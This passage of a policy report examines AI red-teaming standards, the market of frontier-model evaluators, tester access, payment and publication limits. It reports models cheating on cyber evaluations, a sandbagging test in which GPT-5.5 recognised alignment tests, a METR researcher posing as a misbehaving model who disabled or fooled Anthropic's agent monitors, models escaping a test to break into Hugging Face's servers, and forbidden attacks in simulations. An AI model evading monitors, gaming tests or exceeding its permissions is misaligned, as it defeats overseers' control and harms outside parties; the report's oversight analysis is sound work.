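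The Chinese standard shows that there are standards for testing what general-purpose models will say. A tester who samples 500 questions instead of 1,000 violates it, and a model that refuses only 94% of forbidden requests fails the test. But the standard covers a benchmark, so it does not show that red-teaming has standards. Its practical effect is also uncertain. According to the introduction to CSET's translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

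### Why methods and pass marks lag

Attacks change faster than committees can write standards. ISO registered its red-teaming project in April 2025. Ten months later, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding models that cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A committee that had settled on a detailed method in spring 2025 would probably have missed both problems, and would have had to reopen the text twice before the project had published a document.

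Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers can train on the questions, either deliberately or by collecting them from the internet with other training data. To address this, NIST has started a programme in which developers will run their models on "blind" datasets in a closed environment, Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The programme begins with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it doesn't yet help anyone who tests for jailbreaks.

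If a test is secret, outsiders can't tell whether its questions are any good. This matters because earlier research on jailbreaks counted requests for dating tips as harmful. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for telling readers as much as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding weapons data, hacking data and details of jailbreaks.

The Chinese standard separates the two differently, by publishing how many questions a bank needs and on what topics, but not the questions themselves. It partly undoes the benefit by suggesting, as one way to make a model safer, that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. If those questions also end up in the bank for the official assessment, the model's score will be too high.

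Secrecy also keeps the best methods from the people who write standards. Developers have commercial and safety reasons to hide how they attack their own models, so outside committees have to rely largely on published attacks, which developers have often already blocked.

The obvious remedy is to involve AI companies in drafting the standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, all of which develop AI models or services, helped draft the Chinese standard. These companies know what is feasible, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

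The hardest obstacle to setting a pass mark is deciding how much harm to accept, which no experiment can determine. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable for rude jokes but not for nerve agents. Between those extremes, someone has to weigh the fraud that a model makes easier against the honest work it would refuse under tighter rules, and engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to make that choice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks" first among the gaps in British regulation.

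International bodies are even less likely to agree. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, were due at the Singapore meeting where 42119-8 came up. The Chinese standard lists inciting subversion of state power first among its harms, and few democracies would accept that as a test of a safe model. CAISI's remit includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Committees can probably agree on terminology and testing steps, but each government will have to set its own limits.

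### Standardise now or wait

One argument for writing standards now is that developers are already testing their models and publishing results. Without a common method, each developer can test in whatever way makes its model look best. Governments have also passed laws that refer to the state of the art. If no document defines the state of the art, regulators have to accept the company's account of it or argue about it case by case.

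Many known errors in comparing results are unrelated to the newest attacks. A rule that every report must state the number of attempts, the grader's error rates and the active safeguards would have been useful in 2023 and will still be useful when today's jailbreaks are obsolete. Institutes from ten jurisdictions agreed on similar points for benchmarks in the NAAIMES guidance.

Opponents worry that an early standard would lock in weak tests, and the Chinese standard gives them some evidence. It is based on a technical document from February 2024, which already had the bank of 2,000 questions and the 90%, 95% and 5% pass marks. These numbers took effect in a national standard 21 months later. By then, developers had turned chatbots into agents that write code and use computers, but the standard's output tests still consist of questions and answers.

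Even technical details can go out of date in the same way. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent may use on a task. UK AISI showed in 2026 that raising these caps changes how capable a model appears and even how fast frontier models seem to be improving. A standard that still used a cap from 2024 would lead governments to underestimate what models can do, and a developer could report the low figure while complying fully.

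A weak standard may also be worse than none, because a company that has passed an official test has less reason to look for further problems and can defend itself more easily if something goes wrong. A fixed list of tests would certify defences like the 12 published ones, most of which failed once researchers adapted their attacks.

This objection is strong against a standard that lists attacks or sets a permanent pass mark. It is much weaker against common vocabulary and reporting rules, which don't give developers a test to train for. Much of the dispute is therefore about method, where a standard could set the conditions testers work under without prescribing which attacks they use. It might require that testers can read each answer and adapt, that they report their budget, and that they first show their method works on a model known to be unsafe. A team that only ran a list of old jailbreaks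 would fail such a standard, however many prompts it used.

Even these conditions would need frequent revision, since a budget that was generous one year may be trivial the next. ISO normally reviews a technical specification after three years, which may be too slow for a field that is changing this quickly. As recently as December 2023, NIST was still asking the public what steps a red-team exercise should have.

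## Who performs the testing and how large the market is

Even a precise standard would need people to apply it. Critics say there are very few such people, while vendors advertise a booming business in AI red-teaming. Both are roughly right because they are describing different kinds of work.

Thousands of companies need to test AI products that mostly run on another company's model. A bank with a chatbot on its website, for example, wants to know whether the bot will leak account details or quote the wrong interest rate. A competent security firm can test such products with ordinary customer access and known attacks. Only a handful of companies need to test a frontier model before release, to find out whether it would help someone build a biological weapon or try to switch off its developer's monitoring. That work requires access to unreleased versions of the model and testers who understand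 both the danger and the safeguards.

Many firms sell testing for AI products, but few sell in-depth testing of frontier models. Most complaints about a missing industry make sense only if they are about this in-depth testing.

### Developers, contractors and governments

Developers probably do most frontier testing themselves. Their staff have the fullest access to the models and, if Kennedy and colleagues are right, include most of the people able to do expert testing at scale. When developers need more testers, they can hire companies that recruit people to write and grade training data, since red-teaming is similar work. Reflection AI, for example, bought 1,500 hours from Handshake and Mercor, which is roughly nine months of full-time work for one person.

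Scale AI, which ran the cyber-misuse comparison of six models, also began as a data-labelling company. Under its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, developers of any size could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with governments. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow, costly and unlikely to meet demand. Scale stood to gain from that argument. It named mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects for the tests. Such tests are capability evaluations, so the agreement added little to the supply of red-teaming.

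Lists of outside partners can also mislead, because some partners may only review a developer's methods and never attack the model. OpenAI, for example, sorts its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts.

Government institutes are the main testers that neither sell anything to developers nor depend on donors. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) separately tested its biological, hacking and software-development abilities and its safeguards. Only the safeguard tests were red-teaming in the narrow sense. UK AISI has since become one of the most productive attackers of frontier models, but it doesn't offer the safety certification that a buyer or regulator might want. It thinks the science is too immature for outside tests to support one.

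Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that governments could do most of the auditing even if they wanted to. Most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as quickly as AI companies do. They also think it unwise to give one institution all the power to judge AI developers. They propose that private organisations do the auditing under government supervision, so the number of capable private organisations matters.

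### Non-profits that don't charge

METR, one of the best-known outside evaluators of frontier models, is a nonprofit. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. For a risk report published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Most of METR's work is capability evaluation and risk assessment, but it does some red-teaming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher managed to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents with modest effort. Monitors that also covered their notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Few outsiders could have run this exercise, because it required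 an insider's access and a good understanding of how a model might misbehave.

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from contributions and none from selling services, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2 million, about half of that on salaries. Its funders include foundations, wealthy individuals and UK AISI, and it now also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing on their models.

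Other non-profits also rely on donations. Epoch AI, a research group that measures what models can do, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant exceeds METR's entire income for 2024, so money for evaluation is available, but it comes from a small number of donors.

Twelve organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many of them to the same charities and finds that staff have moved between those charities, the evaluators and the AI companies. These ties may affect the evaluators' independence. They also make the supply of evaluators more fragile, because several could shrink at the same time if one large donor lost interest in AI evaluation.

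### Firms that charge

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend), has moved from donations towards sales. In January 2026, it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

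Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay fair market value and refuses payment that depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). So at least some frontier evaluation is paid work.

Gray Swan sells developers several kinds of red-teaming, including an automated attacker, public competitions and private teams chosen from the competitions' best performers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises more than 15,000 red-teamers. Its two 2025 competitions drew far fewer people, so the 15,000 are better understood as a recruiting pool than as a workforce.

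Investors have also funded companies that test frontier models. Dina (2026) reports in *Schwartz* that Alice, which red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million in August 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital. Alice's valuation is in dispute. Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models' hacking abilities, announced $80 million of funding in September 2025.

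| Supplier | What it mainly tests | Who pays | Sign of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | British taxpayers | £100 million announced for its forerunner in 2023 |
| METR | Whether developers could lose control of AI agents | Donors | METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | Clients | Apollo Research put six evaluators on a four-month pilot at OpenAI |
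| Gray Swan | Jailbreaks and hijacked agents | Clients | Over 15,000 people in its pool |
| Irregular | Hacking abilities | Clients | $80 million raised |
| Alice | Developers' models | Clients | $140 million raised |

These figures can't be added up because some are investment and others are revenue, and neither measures how many tests a company can run. Alice raised about ten times METR's 2024 income, but it may spend most of the money it raised on sales or on products for ordinary businesses.

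Consultancies and defence contractors have far more staff than any of these specialists. Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator, and Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary from one prompt to the next. The criticism is fair. A large contractor may be well placed to test such things for a client's own systems, but that doesn't mean its thousands of consultants could judge a protocol for growing a pathogen.

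### Britain's 524 firms

Britain has published an unusually detailed official count of companies that check AI systems. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 524 firms supply "AI assurance" in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the underlying analysis.

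This figure is weak evidence that red-teaming has an industry, because assurance includes advice, training and help with paperwork as well as technical tests. Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 33 do assurance for AI they have adopted themselves, and 182 are diversified firms for which assurance is one line of business. The other 84 are specialists, and most of them are small, but a government study in 2023 had found only 17. The count also excludes non-profits, so an organisation like METR wouldn't appear in it even if it were British.

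DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders suggests that few customers ask for red-teaming by name. Only 35% were familiar with it, compared with 98% for risk assessments and 94% for performance testing. Some businesses may be buying adversarial tests as part of ordinary security work, but nothing in the survey suggests that red-teaming accounts for much of the £1.01 billion.

Official forecasts are even less useful for estimating how many red-teamers will be employed, because they vary so much with their assumptions. In November 2024, DSIT projected that the assurance market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the market's potential at over £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much, assuming that the barriers to wider use of AI go away.

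The roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the British market and the quality of what they sell as "currently unclear". Firms report struggling to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and standards. Existing certificates don't help customers much, because no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

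Businesses in the crowded market can find plenty of sellers but may struggle to tell which are good, because they lack reliable information about them. Frontier developers, by contrast, face a shortage of testers.

### Who has bought the start-ups

Security companies have bought many of the start-ups that test or protect AI products. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, and Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI in April 2025. In September 2025, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera and F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI.

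These deals reduce the number of independent companies, but not necessarily the amount of testing. A start-up's tools may reach far more customers through Cisco's sales force. The buyer's other interests matter more than the number of companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that Cisco has since released its own security models. The company therefore now develops AI as well as testing it.

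AI developers do more damage to the supply of outside testers when they buy into testing companies. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes a popular open-source tool for red-teaming applications. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale. People can still use Promptfoo's tool or hire Scale, but a rival developer has reason to hesitate before showing either company an unreleased model.

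Evaluators have proposed excluding organisations with ties to frontier AI companies from the most sensitive work, in which evaluators work inside a developer for long periods. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for these evaluators' employers to be neither owned nor governed by frontier AI companies, and to have no "other significant commercial business" with them.

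Promptfoo would fail the ownership test. Scale might pass it, because Meta holds a minority stake, but would probably fail the commercial test, because it sells training data to AI developers. Apollo Research could eventually fail the commercial test too if a frontier developer became a large customer for its monitoring software. Applied strictly, the rule would reduce the already small number of suppliers and push testers to choose between selling products and being trusted as evaluators.

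The acquisitions explain little of the shortage of people to test frontier models, because most of the start-ups sold outright worked mainly on protecting business applications. METR and Apollo Research remain independent and are short of staff for other reasons.

### What a new tester would have to pay for

Qualified staff are the scarcest resource in testing. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR has to assess increasingly complicated arguments about how companies trained their models and built their safeguards. It therefore has to compete with frontier labs for people who might otherwise work there. METR's filing for 2024 shows that its best-paid technical employee earned $243,560, which is a lot for a charity. A new firm would have to match such salaries before it had any clients, and it couldn't offer a share in a fast-growing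 AI company, as a lab can.

Brundage and colleagues see universities as an obvious source of extra auditors, because many graduate students and researchers already have the technical skills, though they would need training in how to conduct an audit. Recruiting from universities would probably add more people with general machine-learning expertise than people with expertise in biological weapons, where there are far fewer suitable specialists.

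The cost of computing is another barrier. Evaluators told Axios that larger tests were using so much computing power that benchmarks for hacking skills were becoming unaffordable. In July 2026, Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant solely for its computing budget. METR avoids some of the expense because developers let it use their models for free, but a newcomer can't count on getting the same access.

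Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. Attackers stole a key from METR in March 2026 and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A five-person start-up would need similar protection before a developer could sensibly give it access to an unreleased model.

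Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt the developer's sales or share price. An auditor with a few million dollars might reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining.

Test material can cost more than any of this. EquiStamp, a company that builds and runs evaluations, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that to build the test responsibly, the company would have to buy information about zero-days on the exploit market. A single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices.

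If the benchmark needed 40 flaws, buying them would cost $2 million to $4 million, or between a quarter and a half of METR's 2024 spending, not counting the cost of running the models. The flaws would also lose their value quickly. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw and fixes it, the details usually become public, and a later model may have been trained on them. If the tester keeps the flaw secret to preserve the benchmark, everyone who uses the software stays exposed.

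One frontier AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would mean letting a model search other people's systems for flaws. A safer option would be to have a model search copies of open-source software on an isolated machine. METR now says AI systems can find new exploits, so this might be far cheaper than buying zero-days. But a benchmark made this way would contain only flaws that an existing model could find, so it would be a poor test of whether a new model could find harder ones.

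Canal's example is extreme. Testing whether a chatbot will write a phishing email requires no secret material, and a clever amateur can find a jailbreak with a laptop. The high prices apply to testing the most dangerous abilities of the most capable models, and will tend to rise as models master the cheaper tests.

### What is still missing

A service that only five or six companies need is unlikely to attract 500 sellers, so the small number of suppliers that test frontier models doesn't prove that the market has failed. A better test is whether those suppliers could meet demand if every frontier developer asked for serious testing at once.

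Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the company's evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. They include METR again, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

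METR's team at Anthropic has six people, the same number as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If five developers each hosted three teams of this size, they would need 90 evaluators. METR lists 25 technical staff in total, who also do research. Apollo Research expected to run more hiring rounds in the second half of 2026, but for policy and national security staff as well as researchers, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

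Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because it has too few staff. This seems right if a meaningful check must be able to rule out serious problems across a whole company, but it is too harsh if finding some of them is enough. A single METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors, and UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in about six hours. Small teams can show that a defence has failed, but they can't test thousands of combinations of harms, languages and tools for every new model.

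The claim that there is "no commercial market" for red-teaming is therefore too broad. Businesses can choose among many firms to test their products, and a frontier developer can buy hours of human attacks, an automated attacker or an evaluation for scheming. The claim is true of deep, independent testing of frontier models, which buyers cannot order from several interchangeable suppliers. Some of the best of that work has no price because donors or taxpayers fund it. A government that distrusted METR's conclusions about a model would have trouble finding a second organisation with the staff and access to repeat the work.

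The field is short of perhaps a hundred people with an unusual mix of skills, far fewer than the 12,572 who already work in British AI assurance. Training another hundred is not a huge undertaking, but it would relieve the shortage only if developers gave them access. Brundage and colleagues also complain that, as of December 2025, only a select few evaluators received early or privileged access, and most had to test the same public versions as everyone else.

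## Access, payment and what companies do with the findings

A tester with only the public version of a model can show that a customer can make it fail, but not what it would do without its filters or whether the developer's account of its own testing is accurate. For closed models, the developer decides how much more access a tester gets.

### From the public product to the company's files

| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
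|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a customer can make it misbehave | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack |
| An unreleased version with its safeguards | The same, before customers face the risk | Whether the developer will change it before release |
| A version without safeguards | How much help the model could give someone who got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
| The model's reasoning text | Whether the model recognised the test or planned to cheat | Whether the text is complete |
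| The weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and some of its inner workings | Whether the developer's monitoring would catch misuse |
| Company documents and staff | Whether the developer's safety claims follow from its evidence | Whether the safeguards work as described |

The version without safeguards is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer trains to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave such a model to a panel of experts before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like them compared with a novice. If they had tested the ordinary version, they might have learned mostly which requests it refuses.

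Testing only the helpful-only version can mislead too. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, and finds that companies rarely evaluate both. Suppose a model gives workable answers to 80% of weapons questions without its safeguards and 1% with them. A reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate what most users could get from the model, and one who saw only the second wouldn't know how much depends on the safeguards.

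A model's reasoning text can change how testers interpret its answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that METR and Apollo Research have used this text in their evaluations since GPT-5. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test after learning that a high score might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the runs without the threat. A tester who saw only the answers might have concluded that GPT-5.5 doesn't hide its abilities, but given the reasoning, it is safer to conclude that it didn't hide them in a situation it often took to be a test.

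Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it and run it as often as their computers allow, but this takes money as well as permission. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with them. It then asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the retraining, because few organisations outside the big labs have the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI says it changed the final procedure in response to some of the reviewers' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

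An assessor can also work from documents alone, without using the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, calls one version of this approach a holistic review. The assessor follows the argument from test results to the release decision and looks for mistakes, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. The forum concedes that documents describe safeguards as designed, so the assessor may not learn how they perform under attack.

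Evaluators can reach some conclusions only with access to a company's private records. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached these conclusions by prompting the public version of Claude, because the assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up research inside the company.

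Readers of an evaluation need to know how much the evaluator could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, with higher levels justifying more confidence in the findings.

### Days instead of weeks

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors the version of a model it intends to release. It gives them more access when it thinks a test requires it to. For GPT-5, assessors got early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations read the model's reasoning directly.

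The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach across its members, in which assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" after showing that they can protect it. For adversarial testing, it suggests giving testers a model with representative safeguards, a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time rediscovering them, and a clear statement of which content is unacceptable. The forum presents its report as an account of emerging practice. It recommends "sufficient time" for holistic reviews but doesn't specify how long.

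In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their time with new models before release had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on how fast they could use it. Axios didn't say how many testers or which developers this involved, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is.

The British government has published a useful yardstick for these complaints. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, sorts tests into three tiers:

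- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Tests with some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks.
- Full expert red-teaming can take several weeks.

Better tools have probably shortened some of this work since then, but other parts now take longer because agents can attempt long tasks. By the institute's figures, a tester with five days could run the automated tests but would struggle to check and report the results properly. The institute also warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

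A short testing window is more limiting when organisations share a connection. Suppose ten organisations share a connection that accepts 60 requests a minute, and a single run of an agent takes 500 requests. In five days of continuous use, each organisation could complete about 86 runs. If none of them failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3.5%. In four weeks, each could complete about 480 runs, which would lower the limit to about 0.6% if again none failed.

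Low quotas can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI points out that when UK AISI raised the computing budget for its hacking tests tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who runs out of quota has measured only a lower bound on the model's ability, which readers could easily mistake for its upper limit.

More time for testing before release would not address every concern. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad goals could do harm well before release, during training or internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, so the cost of testing now includes facilities secure enough to contain the model. METR said at the end of August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its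 own evaluations.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also attack a public model without asking its developer. They don't have to please the company, but they take a legal risk. Chatbots' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, so a tester who tries a jailbreak may be breaking a contract and could lose their account.

In the United States, a developer could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law covers prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a test for racial bias or bad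 medical advice may not count as security research.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of bans and lawsuits discourages useful work. They asked developers to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a developer would agree not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would protect their accounts, for example by letting a university vouch for a researcher or by offering a transparent appeal against a suspension.

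OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, although the proposal still described the scope as ambiguous. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined researchers' request for an exemption from section 1201 for good-faith testing of AI models. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law. On that reasoning, protection has to come from the companies themselves or from a different law.

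In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group borrowed more from software security. They called for standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports between companies, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

Criminals who claim to be researchers pose little problem for the legal promise, because a developer can examine what somebody did before deciding whether the promise covers them. It clearly would not cover a person who used the output to commit fraud. Protecting accounts is more difficult because the developer has to decide while the attack is going on, and sparing everyone who claims good intentions would undermine the monitoring that makes attacks harder to carry out. Letting universities vouch for people would help academics but would do little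 for talented amateurs, who may be among the best attackers, judging by the public competitions. Even a fully protected outsider can test only the public product.

### The company chooses, pays and can exclude the tester

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

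OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. This rule removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who wants to test next year's model still needs another invitation. Some assessors, including METR, refuse payment, but they need an invitation too. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is why testing windows are short and connections are limited.

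Gyges objects to METR's role at Anthropic on similar grounds, since Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. Gyges also applies the standards for accountants, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

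Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier lab are well placed to evaluate its models. They have a point, since a rule that excluded everyone with ties to the labs would leave very few competent evaluators.

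Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is nevertheless paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

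Evaluators that depend on developers still publish unwelcome results. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold within weeks of getting employee-like access. UK AISI, which relies on developers for access but not for money, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in its simulations. A developer's influence is more likely to keep an evaluator from proposing certain tests, or to change how it words a doubtful case, and outsiders can't see either effect.

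### What testers may publish

Developers also have some control over what testers say afterwards. Under the sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, a tester's results and the terms themselves are OpenAI's confidential information. Testers may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI first approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One of the published excerpts exempts results from models already available to the public and ends most of the secrecy after two years, by which time the tested model will probably be obsolete.

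Anthropic has loosened its terms with METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. It can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes.

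Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on the missing evidence and describe in general terms what it had left out. Readers know that something is missing, which they might not under a veto. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them.

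Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement in this way. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could simply verify. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't challenge an evaluator's reasoning or turn it into a standard. This is a good argument for publishing how companies and evaluators test for such behaviour. It is less persuasive for details of how AI speeds up research, because they could help competitors move faster, which would harm safety as well as the company's business.

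Companies also limit access to protect sensitive information. Anthropic says that some of its information would be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum especially wants to protect weights and training data. The attacks on METR's systems in 2026 show that evaluators are targets too. These are sensible reasons to keep weights on the developer's machines and to redact working jailbreaks. They don't explain why a tester should get five days instead of twenty, which is more likely due to a rush to release the model.

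### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Testers who want more than access to the model depend on the developer's staff to explain how it works. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations between staff and testers.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details.

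The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

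Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the policies it says the three broke or what they shared. Both accounts may be partly true, if a researcher gave METR something that it needed for its investigation but that a policy barred sharing. Whatever happened, other employees now have reason to be careful. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even an evaluator who works in the building and can interview anyone will learn less if employees worry about their jobs. A contract could reduce the problem by stating in advance what staff may tell an evaluator.

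### 154 findings without a public response

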